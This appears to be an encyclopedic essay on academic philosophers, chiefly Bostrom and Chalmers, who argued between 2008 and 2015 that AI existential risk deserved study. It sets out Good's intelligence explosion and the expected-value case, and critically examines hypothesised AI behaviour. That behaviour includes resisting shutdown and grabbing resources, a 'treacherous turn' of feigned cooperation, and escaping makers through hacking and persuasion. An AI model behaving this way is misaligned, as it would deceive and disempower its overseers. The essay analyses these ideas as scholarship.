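# Academic philosophers who argued that AI risk deserved attention, 2008–2015

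## What AI risk meant in 2008 and where philosophers stood

Between 2008 and 2015, a few academic philosophers began to argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might one day do enormous harm, perhaps causing human extinction, and that universities should study the danger. Writers on the subject call this possibility AI risk. Most of these philosophers were already known for their work on other questions: Nick Bostrom at Oxford for probability, David Chalmers at the Australian National University for consciousness, and Huw Price, then at Sydney, for the nature of time.

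In 2008 AI risk was a marginal subject in academia. A computer had beaten the world chess champion eleven years earlier, but existing programs could handle only a narrow range of tasks, and no known machine had come close to causing a catastrophe of this kind. The case for concern rested on arguments about machines that did not exist. The most influential of those arguments was more than forty years old.

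### Good's intelligence explosion

This argument came from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who worked as a statistician with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. It appears in Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most later writers date to 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself. Those machines could design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

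A contemporary of Good's had remarked that nobody would bother to build a machine as clever as a person, since people can make human brains more cheaply by having children. Good replied, in a passage James Barrat quotes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, that if engineers could match an ordinary mind at all, they could probably exceed every mind at double the cost. He also thought someone would probably build such a machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

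Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but this is the weakest part of his argument. A machine can be better than people at designing machines and still struggle to design one better than itself. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI with no university post, compared the problem to a nuclear pile, where the reaction grows only if each neutron produces more than one new neutron on average. Likewise, if each gain in a machine's intelligence produces a further gain half as large, the total never exceeds twice the original gain. Yudkowsky noted that on many computing problems, each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing power, which gives sceptics a good reason to expect gains to shrink in this way. He also pointed out that human evolution did not need ten times as long for each later step in brainpower,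 though he admitted that the comparison was heavily oversimplified. Neither point shows how much a machine would gain from rewriting its own software. Chalmers also had to treat that gain as an assumption when he put Good's argument into formal premises in 2010.

Writers on machine intelligence discussed its dangers from early on. In a 1951 passage reproduced in Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early writing on the subject, Turing expected machines to take control at some stage. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that the intelligence explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. His 1965 paper opened with the claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. According to Barrat, Good wrote in a private biographical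 note in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

### Four terms

Later writers replaced Good's "ultraintelligent machine" with *superintelligence*, meaning a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. A system that no human can beat at chess does not qualify unless it also outdoes the best lawyers, biologists and generals.

Nick Bostrom introduced the term *existential risk* in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The Black Death and the Second World War fall outside the definition because humanity recovered from both. Bostrom considered the 1945 atomic bomb test the first man-made existential risk, since some people at the time worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists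 now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counted it as a risk because people must decide on the knowledge they have, and in 1945 they could not rule it out. To call AI an existential risk in his sense is therefore only to say that the possibility deserves some probability.

Bostrom's 2002 paper also illustrates the whole worry with a short example. Someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The example depends on two assumptions that Bostrom named ten years later.

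One is the *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom (2012) stated in *The Superintelligent Will* as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant system could care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrowed the moral philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan very well. If intelligence means only this skill, a highly intelligent system need not see that its goal is worthless. The argument leaves open whether anyone can in practice build such a planner without giving it a wider understanding of what matters. Bostrom claimed only that the combination was possible, and he added that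 it might be hard to give a machine any particular goal on purpose.

The other is *instrumental convergence*: agents with very different final goals would tend to seek similar means, because some things are useful for almost any purpose. Bostrom compares this to filing a tax return, which few people have an urge to do but most do anyway, because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. The standard example for machines comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), who argued that a chess-playing robot, unless designed with special care, would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Even without a will to live, the robot would have a reason to stay on, because it cannot play chess once it is switched off.

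*The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), an essay by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University site, objects that a chess program searches only among chess moves and its goal has no meaning outside that space, so more computing power would never lead it to guard its own power supply. This is right about ordinary chess programs, but it does not apply to a system that can act in the physical world and whose model of that world includes the off switch. Omohundro's argument depends on a system of that kind, and in 2008 the disagreement was largely about whether anyone would build one.

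### Where people discussed the danger, and where they did not

The theme appeared first in fiction. The earliest case in a survey, *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, is Samuel Butler, who was writing in 1872 about machines that might become conscious and turn on their makers. Good was concerned enough about the association with fiction to insist that his remarks were "worthy of emphasis outside of science fiction", but the association did not weaken much. Vernor Vinge, who did most to popularise the word "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), taught mathematics and computing, but many of his readers knew him as a novelist.

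After fiction, the discussion of AI risk continued on the internet. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit devoted to the intelligence explosion. In a statement of its aims, the institute dismissed the "robot rebellion" as fiction and said the danger was that an indifferent AI might use the scarce resources people need to survive for something else. In 2001 Bostrom announced the draft that became *Existential Risks* and asked for comments in a post titled *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, on the website of the Foresight Institute, a Californian nanotechnology organisation. In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued at length in blog posts over how fast an AI could improve itself. The arguments were often careful, but blog posts are not refereed, and a philosopher building a career had little reason to read them.

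There was little academic work on existential risk. Bostrom (2009) counted three serious books and one major paper on the subject in recent years, and in 2002 he had complained that scholars had written more about the life-habits of the dung fly. One of the books was *The End of the World* (1996) by John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada. Computers were one of many threats Leslie covered, along with war, pollution, disease and more exotic dangers. He then asked why anyone should prolong human history at all. In *The end is nigh* (1996), an essay about the book, he noted that computers helped to control nuclear weapons and ran information systems that might break down. He also reported that some AI researchers thought it might be a good thing if computers replaced everybody.

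His pessimism, though, came from the doomsday argument, a piece of probability theory he credited to the cosmologist Brandon Carter. Roughly one in ten of all the humans who have ever been born are alive now. If the species dies out soon, people alive today have an ordinary place in its history; if it spreads through the galaxy, they are among the earliest one in 10,000 or fewer. Since the ordinary place is less surprising, living now is evidence for early extinction. Leslie had first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5 per cent, and the argument raised his estimate to 40. (Bostrom's 2009 survey gives his figure as 30.) Applied in full, the argument would have raised it to about 98 per cent, because one in ten against one in 10,000 multiplies the odds by 1,000. Leslie evidently discounted the argument heavily, and *Risking human extinction* (Leslie 1999) mentions a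 weakened form that allows for a world whose future is not yet fixed.

Philosophers who wrote about AI itself were mostly asking other questions, such as whether a machine could think. In 1950 Turing proposed replacing that question with a test of whether machines can pass for human in written conversation, and philosophers argued about the test for the next half-century. In the best-known contribution, John Searle's Chinese room argument of 1980, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for matching Chinese symbols, and so returns sensible answers to questions in Chinese without understanding a word. Searle concluded that a computer running a program understands no more than that person does. Even if Searle was right, this does little to allay the worry about superintelligence, because whether a system that plans well is dangerous depends on what it does. Consciousness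 does matter to how bad it would be for computers to replace people. Leslie doubted that computers, however smart, would ever be truly conscious, and if he was right, a world in which they had replaced people would contain no lives worth living.

Machine ethics, a younger field, asked how to program moral rules or moral judgement into robots, such as when a military robot may fire or what a care robot should do when a patient refuses medicine. The two conversations met briefly in 2008 at AGI-08, a conference on general-purpose AI. The roboticist Ron Arkin finished a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he had been discussing chess machines. Omohundro replied, in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), that even a robot built to play chess could be harmful.

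### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that AI risk "deserves attention" may mean that catastrophe is likely, only that it is possible enough for somebody to study, or that AI risk should get money and talent ahead of other causes, such as malaria or climate change. These claims need different evidence.

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom argued that it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent. He thought even a probability of about 1 per cent would merit very serious attention because so much was at stake. Reducing such risks, he wrote, should be a "dominant consideration" for anyone acting out of concern for humankind as a whole. The 25 per cent figure covered nuclear war, engineered disease and misused nanotechnology as well as AI. He gave no separate figure for AI, though he ranked badly programmed superintelligence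 fourth among the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct.

Leslie's case shows that a person can think AI risk worth studying without thinking disaster likely. If we set aside the doomsday argument, which many philosophers reject, we are left with his original estimate of about a one in twenty chance of human extinction over five hundred years from all the threats on his list combined. The share from computers must be smaller still. A reader who accepts that estimate should expect humanity to survive, but can still think it foolish for nobody to study the risk.

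Ranking AI risk above other causes requires further premises. The usual argument relies on expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If extinction would kill seven billion people, a project that lowers its chance by one in a million saves 7,000 lives in expectation, not counting future generations. Bostrom (2011) concluded more generally in *The concept of existential risk* that, on many theories of value, even small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. Much of that value depends on people who do not yet exist, and Leslie complained that numerous philosophers denied any duty to bring them into existence. The calculation also assumes that the project works, which pessimism about AI does not establish. In his late note, Good thought that international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. If he was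 right, that is a reason to spend the money on something else.

### Why reputation counted

AI risk in 2008 had no accident record or experiments for outsiders to examine, and few people outside computing could judge whether a machine like Omohundro's was a serious prospect. University administrators and newspaper editors in that position tend to judge a subject by who is willing to discuss it. The reviewer of *The End of the World* in the London Review of Books established Leslie's standing before turning to his reasoning, calling the book "no ordinary millennial manifesto" and Leslie a "sophisticated philosopher of science". By contrast, Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled that he had expected his first audiences to start working out safe designs, but some people stood up, red in the face, and screamed.

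Judging a subject by who takes it seriously is reasonable up to a point, but crude. Scholars with a reputation to lose have some incentive to check an argument before they endorse it. But eminence in the philosophy of time is no qualification in computer science, and respected people may avoid a subject simply because other respected people do, a pattern Price later named the "reputation trap". Bostrom had offered simpler explanations for the neglect in 2002: the gravest risks came from technologies that people had only begun to understand, the subject was speculative and crossed many disciplines, and it was depressing. If any of these explanations is right, the silence of most philosophers in 2008 was poor evidence that they had examined the arguments and rejected them.

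## Nick Bostrom at Oxford: from anthropic reasoning to superintelligence

Nick Bostrom had examined the arguments about AI risk and accepted many of them. By 2008 he had been publishing on existential risk for six years and had directed an Oxford institute that studied such questions for three. He had long been working on the subject when David Chalmers, Huw Price and others took up AI risk after 2008.

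Bostrom grew up in Sweden and took his doctorate at the London School of Economics with a thesis on probability. Many people outside philosophy knew him as a transhumanist, someone who thinks people should use technology to move beyond the limits of human biology. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he argued that humanity would also suffer an existential catastrophe if it survived but never developed advanced technology, because it would lose most of what it might have become.

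### What survivors can infer from surviving

Bostrom's thesis grew into *Anthropic Bias* (2002), a book about observation selection effects, which are distortions that arise because evidence reaches only people who are in a position to collect it. A fisherman whose net has a wide mesh should not conclude from his catch that the lake has no small fish. Similarly, observers can only find themselves on planets where life began, so we can infer little about how often life begins from the fact that Earth has life.

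Bostrom proposed that a person should reason as though he were a random pick from all the observers of his kind. John Leslie's doomsday argument depends on some rule like this, because it asks how surprising it would be to have been born so early in a long human history. Bostrom discussed the argument at length in *Anthropic Bias* but thought it inconclusive, because the result depends on who counts as an observer of one's kind. Someone who compares himself with every human who will ever live reaches Leslie's pessimistic conclusion, but he may not if he chooses a narrower group, and Bostrom saw no principle that requires everyone to choose the wider one.

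Selection effects also weaken the evidence from humanity's track record. People have lived with asteroids, volcanoes and epidemics for hundreds of thousands of years, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that such things rarely destroy a species, because anyone who can look back on a record has survived so far, whether the dangers were small or large. In 2005 Bostrom and the cosmologist Max Tegmark applied this point to a breakdown of the vacuum of space, a hypothetical event that would destroy every planet it reached. Earth's long survival cannot show that such events are rare, so they looked instead at when Earth formed. If these events were common, few places would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. Earth formed fairly late, and from this they calculated that such events happen at most about once in a billion years.

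In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Bostrom, the astronomer Milan Ćirković and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg extended the point to disasters on Earth. A large enough impact or eruption in the recent geological past would have prevented humans from evolving, so human geologists will find no such event in that period, however often such disasters happen. Counting past catastrophes can therefore make the danger look smaller than it is. According to *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a University of Oxford case study compiled to show the public effects of Bostrom's research, the editors of the journal *Risk Analysis* gave the article their award for best paper of the year.

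Bostrom also used humanity's present place in history as evidence about its future. In a note to his 2013 paper, he points out that if civilisation repeatedly collapsed and recovered, as some writers imagine, it would be odd for us to be living in the first cycle. If ten cycles with similar populations were normal, only one person in ten would live in the first. Our position is therefore some evidence that civilisations more often end, or change permanently, than keep collapsing and recovering.

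Bostrom used similar reasoning in his 2003 simulation argument. He claimed that at least one of three things must be true: nearly all civilisations die out before they can run detailed computer simulations of people like their ancestors; nearly all of those that could run them choose not to; or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation, because simulated people would vastly outnumber the rest. If civilisations nearly always die out first, ours probably will too. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks also included the possibility that we live in a simulation and somebody shuts it down.

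Anthropic reasoning does not yield a probability of disaster from machines. Bostrom's work on selection effects shows that humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety from natural dangers than it seems, and there is no comparable record for superintelligence. In his 2013 paper, he still judges the natural risks very small for the next century and places most of the danger in technologies not yet invented. Anthropic reasoning had led him to ask how long humanity would last, but he needed other arguments to show why the answer mattered so much and why AI might shorten humanity's future.

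### Counting the people who might live

Bostrom took up the first of those tasks in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a paper about what the universe could hold if humanity spread through it. He argued that utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, should care more about preventing extinction than about developing space travel quickly. A utilitarian might favour speed because each year of delay wastes starlight that could support people. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years wastes less than one per cent of the time available, whereas extinction wastes all of it. Lowering the chance of extinction by a single percentage point is therefore worth more than avoiding such a delay.

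Ten years later, Bostrom turned this into the calculation that readers most often associate with him. For simplicity, he assumed that lives are usually good, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person exists yet. He took Derek Parfit's estimate that Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and supposed that a billion people could live on it sustainably. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each.

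Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or one chance in a hundred million, would save a hundred million lives in expectation (10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸). Bostrom called this estimate conservative because it ignores space travel. He put the lower bound at 10³⁴ years of human life if people settled other star systems, and at 10⁵⁴ years, or about 10⁵² lives of ordinary length, if future minds ran on computers.

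He then gave that last figure only a 1 per cent chance of being right and considered a much smaller reduction in risk, a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. He wrote that the benefit would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, which is 10²⁰ lives. His own inputs give 10³⁰ (10⁵² lives, multiplied by one hundredth for the doubt and by 10⁻²⁰ for the reduction), so he understated his result by a factor of ten billion. The error does not undermine his conclusion, but it shows a problem with the method. If an error of that size makes no practical difference, the calculation cannot be used to choose between an excellent project and a nearly useless one, because both rank above almost everything else.

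Bostrom used these sums to derive a rule he called *maxipok*: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb and acknowledged that there are other moral ends. But he argued from it that even saving a billion lives today would almost certainly matter more through its side effects on the risk of extinction, good or bad, than through the lives themselves. He stated this claim about priority more bluntly in the title of a December 2011 version of the paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as the Most Important Task for Humanity*.

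### When tiny probabilities outweigh everything

The standard objection is that a method like this lets any large enough imagined stake dictate what people do, however improbable it is. Bostrom had written one of the best-known statements of this problem, a short dialogue called *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). In it, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him with an enormous reward. Pascal is nearly certain that the man is lying, but whatever tiny probability he gives to the promise, the mugger can name a reward big enough to outweigh it. Pascal always maximises expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

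Bostrom did not solve this problem in the 2013 paper. He wrote in a note that theories which add up value across people have "important unresolved issues" with infinite values and extremely small chances, and that he would not discuss them there. The rest of the paper gives a partial reply, beginning with estimates of the risk. People who had studied the matter typically put the total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent. An informal poll of mostly academic experts produced a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction by 2100. The British government's Stern Review on climate change had assumed a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction in its economic analysis, which comes to 9.5 per cent over a century. If these figures are anywhere near right, an existential catastrophe is far more likely than the mugger keeping his promise.

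These figures are weak, though. Bostrom conceded that the estimates relied heavily on subjective judgement and that the people polled might not represent wider expert opinion. The Stern figure was an assumption made to discount future benefits.

He had a better argument for refusing to call a risk negligible. Suppose a careful analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis contains a hidden mistake. If the disaster would have a one in a thousand probability given the mistake, the overall risk is about one in a million. That is a thousand times higher than the analysis suggested, and most of it comes from the possibility that the experts are wrong. This is a sound reason to distrust very low estimates, but it does not by itself show that a risk is high.

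Even if the total risk is large, part of the objection remains, because a single donor or researcher can change that risk only slightly. Nobody in 2013 knew how much a given project would change it, or in which direction, and enormous stakes increase the importance of small chances of doing harm as well as good. Bostrom himself warned that speculative talk of catastrophe could serve as an excuse for aggression, costly security bureaucracies or the loss of civil liberties, and that clumsy attempts at prevention could easily increase existential risk.

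However, even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction would save thousands of living people in expectation, so the case for some research does not depend on astronomical numbers of future people. It does require evidence that a programme of work would achieve that cut.

Bostrom also tried to show that people who are not utilitarians have reason to accept his conclusion. He quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought that people owe loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project, much as a person cares about the shape of his own life. He suggested that people hold the achievements of earlier generations in trust for later ones. He also argued that since we may be badly mistaken about what is valuable, we have reason to keep humanity alive and able to find out. This last argument does not depend on the figures above, so a reader who rejects them can still value it. But agreeing that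 extinction would be terrible does not put its prevention ahead of every other cause, and Bostrom accepted that the priority varies a good deal from one moral theory to another. He noted that the philosopher James Lenman thought it hardly matters when humankind dies out, so long as it does not happen too soon.

### From clever machines to catastrophe

In the 2013 paper, Bostrom treated AI as one danger among several, alongside engineered organisms and molecular nanotechnology. He also counted as a catastrophe a future in which unconscious machines replace people and build a rich civilisation, a possibility raised by Leslie's doubts about conscious computers. He gave his reasons for thinking that AI in particular might end badly in *The Superintelligent Will* and in his book *Superintelligence*, which came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September (Chen 2014, *Is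 Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*).

In 2014, the legal philosopher John Danaher discussed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, and reduced its argument for doom to three theses: orthogonality, instrumental convergence, and the claim that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive lead over everyone else. Together, they describe a system that might want something worthless, would have reason to use up whatever people need to live, and could take control of the future.

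Bostrom argued most fully for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), Danaher found little difference between the book's case for it and the 2012 paper's. An obvious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then want to do it. Bostrom answered with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but he argued that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. If some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire could override them, or a machine could be a superb planner without ever acquiring them. Similarly, he argued that even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational being, a system might lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still be excellent at getting what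 it wants.

This is a good defence of the thesis as a claim about what is possible, but the argument for doom also needs a claim about what engineers are likely to build. Bostrom connects the two by arguing that some goals are easier to program than others. In a passage from the book that Afflictor reprinted, he compared writing a program that counts how many digits of pi a computer has stored with writing one that measures human flourishing or global justice. The first is easy and nobody knows how to do the second, so a machine with a simple, worthless goal is easier to make. The comparison is fair as far as it goes, but it assumes that programmers must write the goal down and that they would run a very powerful system before they had a satisfactory goal for it.

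Bostrom named five means that would serve almost any goal: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. For instance, an agent that lets someone change its goals will probably not achieve the goals it has now. He argued for each of the five but also gave exceptions. An agent might alter its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. It might not try to become more intelligent if it had reliable advisers. Expansion might not be worthwhile if equally powerful rivals had already taken the available resources.

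A modest goal may not make a machine harmless. Bostrom considered a system whose only goal is to make 32 paper clips. Once it has made them, it can still raise the probability that it counted correctly by checking again, and it can use more resources to check more thoroughly. Each check adds less than the one before, but a system that maximizes this probability never stops if checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do. Even a small reason to stop would eventually outweigh the benefit of another check.

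The decisive lead is the least supported step in the argument. The 2012 paper mentions it only as a special case, in which an agent could become the first superintelligence and "thereby potentially obtain a decisive advantage". In the book Bostrom gave it several chapters. He treated the speed of improvement as the effort put into redesigning the system divided by its resistance to further improvement. If a machine rises from human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, no rival is likely to be close behind, and the leader may be able to dominate the world. Several projects may advance side by side if the rise takes decades, without any one of them necessarily taking charge.

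The size of the lead depends on how fast machine intelligence rises, which depends in turn on whether gains in intelligence grow harder to find. That question was also a difficulty for Good's argument. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) gave two reasons to expect a sudden change in *Why We Need Friendly AI*. A machine might improve itself, and by the time someone writes the right software, there may already be enough computing power to run many copies of it. These are reasons to take a fast rise seriously, but neither shows that it is likely.

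Bostrom's argument requires that a machine with a large lead in intelligence could turn it into power over the physical world. In setting out the central argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Gregor Betz (2017, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*) listed as a separate premise that the system has the cognitive and physical means to bring any resources on Earth, people included, under its control. Bostrom supported this premise with a scenario in which a machine uses skills such as hacking, persuasion and invention to escape its makers. Such a scenario can show that a takeover is conceivable, but not how well people would resist.

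Bostrom thought that testing a system and shutting it down if it misbehaves would be a poor safeguard, because a machine that depends on people has reason to cooperate with them whatever its final goal. A system whose goal is to compute digits of pi will be helpful while that yields more digits, and will turn on people once destroying them yields more. In *Superintelligence* he called this the treacherous turn. The argument is right about any planner that understands its situation, but it is hard to test, because Bostrom predicts that safe and dangerous systems alike will behave well while they depend on people.

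Bostrom's conclusion was conditional, since the "default" outcome meant what would happen if nobody solved the problem of control in advance. In Betz's reconstruction, an intelligence explosion is "a serious possibility" and catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one. Bostrom gave much of the book to ways of avoiding catastrophe. Pacific Standard's review *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All* describes one proposal, which was to have the machine pursue the values people would have given it if they were as intelligent as it is. According to the magazine Reason, he also wanted research to advance slowly, under a worldwide collaboration that would stop any one nation from racing ahead.

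The book's case didn't depend on the danger being close, either. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that he and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted research to start early because they thought it might take a long time. In the New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Raffi Khatchadourian reported that many prominent AI researchers thought Bostrom's basic views implausible or a distraction from nearer problems, at a time when AI could barely guide a robot through opening a door. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called the fear a "Frankenstein complex". The robots' clumsiness was a reason to think that superintelligence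 was far off, which Bostrom did not deny. It is weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would be safe, but it does bear on how much money the problem deserved in 2015.

### The essay and the talk

In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom said he wrote *Superintelligence* partly to draw attention to the idea that successful AI would be perhaps the most important event in history and carried a risk people should take seriously. He also wanted to make enough progress that others could see what research to do. The first aim suited a wide audience, and he also pursued it in newspapers, magazines and lectures.

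In September 2014 Slate published *Robots Aren't Out to Get You*, an essay adapted from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It opens by rejecting two popular stories that treat an advanced machine as a kind of person. In one, the machine automatically cares about human values; in the other, it wants to wipe people out from revenge or a love of its own survival. The essay then illustrates the orthogonality thesis by comparing AI with space aliens, which would have evolved and so might care about food, injury or offspring. An AI need not care about any of these.

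The essay explains orthogonality with little loss. It explicitly claims only that a superintelligence would not necessarily share human values. The headline, however, was that readers should be terrified, which suggests that disaster is likely. On the website MetaFilter, the person who opened the discussion *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014) introduced the book as support for readers' fears of Skynet, the computer that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The essay begins by rejecting much the same story. Several commenters replied that chess programs do nothing but play chess, or that self-improving software would soon run out of improvements. Bostrom had discussed resistance to improvement at length in the book, but someone who read only the essay would not have known that.

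Bostrom covered more of the argument in a 2015 talk at TED, whose short lectures reach a large audience online. He argued that machines could surpass brains because transistors switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire perhaps 200 times, and because a computer can fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. He asked his listeners to imagine a machine that is told to make people smile, and that takes over the world and puts electrodes in their faces. He called such cases cartoons, but drew the general lesson that anyone who gives a powerful system an objective should include in it everything they care about.

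The talk simplified the book most in its account of speed. Bostrom told the audience that AI would probably pass the human level without stopping, going from the village idiot to beyond the physicist Ed Witten within moments. In the book this was one case among several, and the decisive lead depended on it. He did say in the talk that a superintelligence would be able to get what it wants "at least in some scenarios", but he did not say which scenarios or how likely they were. He also left out his worry in the book that a superintelligence might create many conscious simulated people to study them, and then destroy them.

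The talk was more cheerful than the essay's headline. Bostrom said he was fairly optimistic that people could solve the problem by building a machine that learns what they value, so that nobody would have to write their values out in code. He gave no probability of catastrophe. He cited a survey in which AI experts' median date for a 50 per cent chance of human-level machines was 2040 or 2050, but that is a forecast of capability, not danger. He explicitly asked for people to work out the control problem in advance, which is the claim that the risk deserves study. He moved towards the claim that it deserves priority only at the end, when he imagined people a million years from now deciding that getting this right was the one thing the present century did that really mattered. He did not present the expected-value calculation that would support that claim.

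### The Future of Humanity Institute by 2015

Bostrom also directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), so his work carried Oxford's name. The institute owed its existence to James Martin, a technology writer and entrepreneur. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom heard through Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, that Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford. Colleagues later said that the university had seated Bostrom next to Martin at a donor dinner, though nobody seems sure of the details. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, its largest gift until then, and a small part of it paid for FHI. The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics also helped in the early days, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*.

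AI was only one of the institute's subjects. In July 2008 Bostrom organised a conference on global catastrophic risks, with speakers and guests from nuclear disarmament, nanotechnology and government. That year he and Ćirković also edited a book of the same name for Oxford University Press. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no academic post, wrote the chapter on AI, and established scientists wrote other chapters. According to a University of Oxford case study, the insurer Amlin took advice from Bostrom and then contributed £900,000 to a joint project on systemic risk, the danger that failures spread through a whole system. This shows that the company found the institute's work useful, but not that it shared Bostrom's views on AI, since systemic risk was a much more conventional concern than superintelligence.

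FHI was still small in 2016, when a Financial Times reporter visited. About a dozen mathematicians, philosophers, computer scientists and engineers worked there, and that afternoon's seminar was on the mathematical probability of alien life. Sandberg had been there almost from the start, and Ćirković had been an outside associate since 2008. The philosophers included Toby Ord, who had worked on global poverty, and for a time Nick Beckstead, who had written his doctoral thesis on the importance of the far future. Carl Shulman, a research associate, wrote one of the replies to David Chalmers's 2010 paper on the singularity with Bostrom.

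## David Chalmers at the ANU: a philosopher of mind examines the intelligence explosion

David Chalmers, who wrote the paper that Shulman and Bostrom answered, had made his name with his work on consciousness. He directed the Centre for Consciousness at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. He called the questions neuroscience can answer, such as how a brain judges distance or controls a hand, the "easy problems" of consciousness. The "hard problem" is why any of this activity comes with experience. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), he argued the point using philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that behave exactly like people but have no inner life.

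### From Hofstadter's lab to the Singularity Summit

Chalmers had trained among AI researchers. In 2026 he told the journalist Chris Hayes, in the *Why Is This Happening?* episode *Are you a 'PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE'?*, that he had studied mathematics in Australia and at Oxford before he began writing to Douglas Hofstadter, known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He then moved to Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University for his doctorate, where he wrote several articles on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units.

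In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers traced his interest in the intelligence explosion to that laboratory in the early 1990s. At the time he thought the idea was his own, but he later supposed that others had influenced him, since he had already come across the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), which discusses it. In 1996 he argued that an intelligence explosion was possible in a discussion with the AI researchers Rod Brooks and Doug Lenat on the Australian television programme *Lateline*. A year later he found the word "singularity" on Eliezer Yudkowsky's website, along with the idea that machines might become faster as well as cleverer with each generation. The thought that all of human history might converge on a single point fascinated him.

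Chalmers first developed these ideas at length in 2009, when he was invited to speak at the Singularity Institute's Singularity Summit in New York. KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* announced him as a headliner with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known popular writer on the singularity. In *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (2009), David Wood, who was in the audience, called him the star speaker of the first day.

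Chalmers later discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, at two New York universities, in Delhi, Tucson and Sydney, and at his own university. On 10 May 2010 he spoke at Oxford's Examination Schools. Oxford Martin School's *The Singularity* (2010) lists Bostrom's institute and the Oxford Centre for Neuroethics as joint organisers.

Philosophers who heard Chalmers speak at the City University of New York disagreed sharply about his argument. Massimo Pigliucci complained on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) that Chalmers read too much science fiction and could not return to the real world afterwards. In *The Singularity and Simulation*, a writer on The Brains Blog found the argument very persuasive, provided that AI is possible at all.

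### Two reasons to study it

Chalmers published the argument in 2010 in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, a 59-page paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He used "singularity" to mean Good's intelligence explosion, not the looser popular sense of technology changing so fast that nobody can predict the results.

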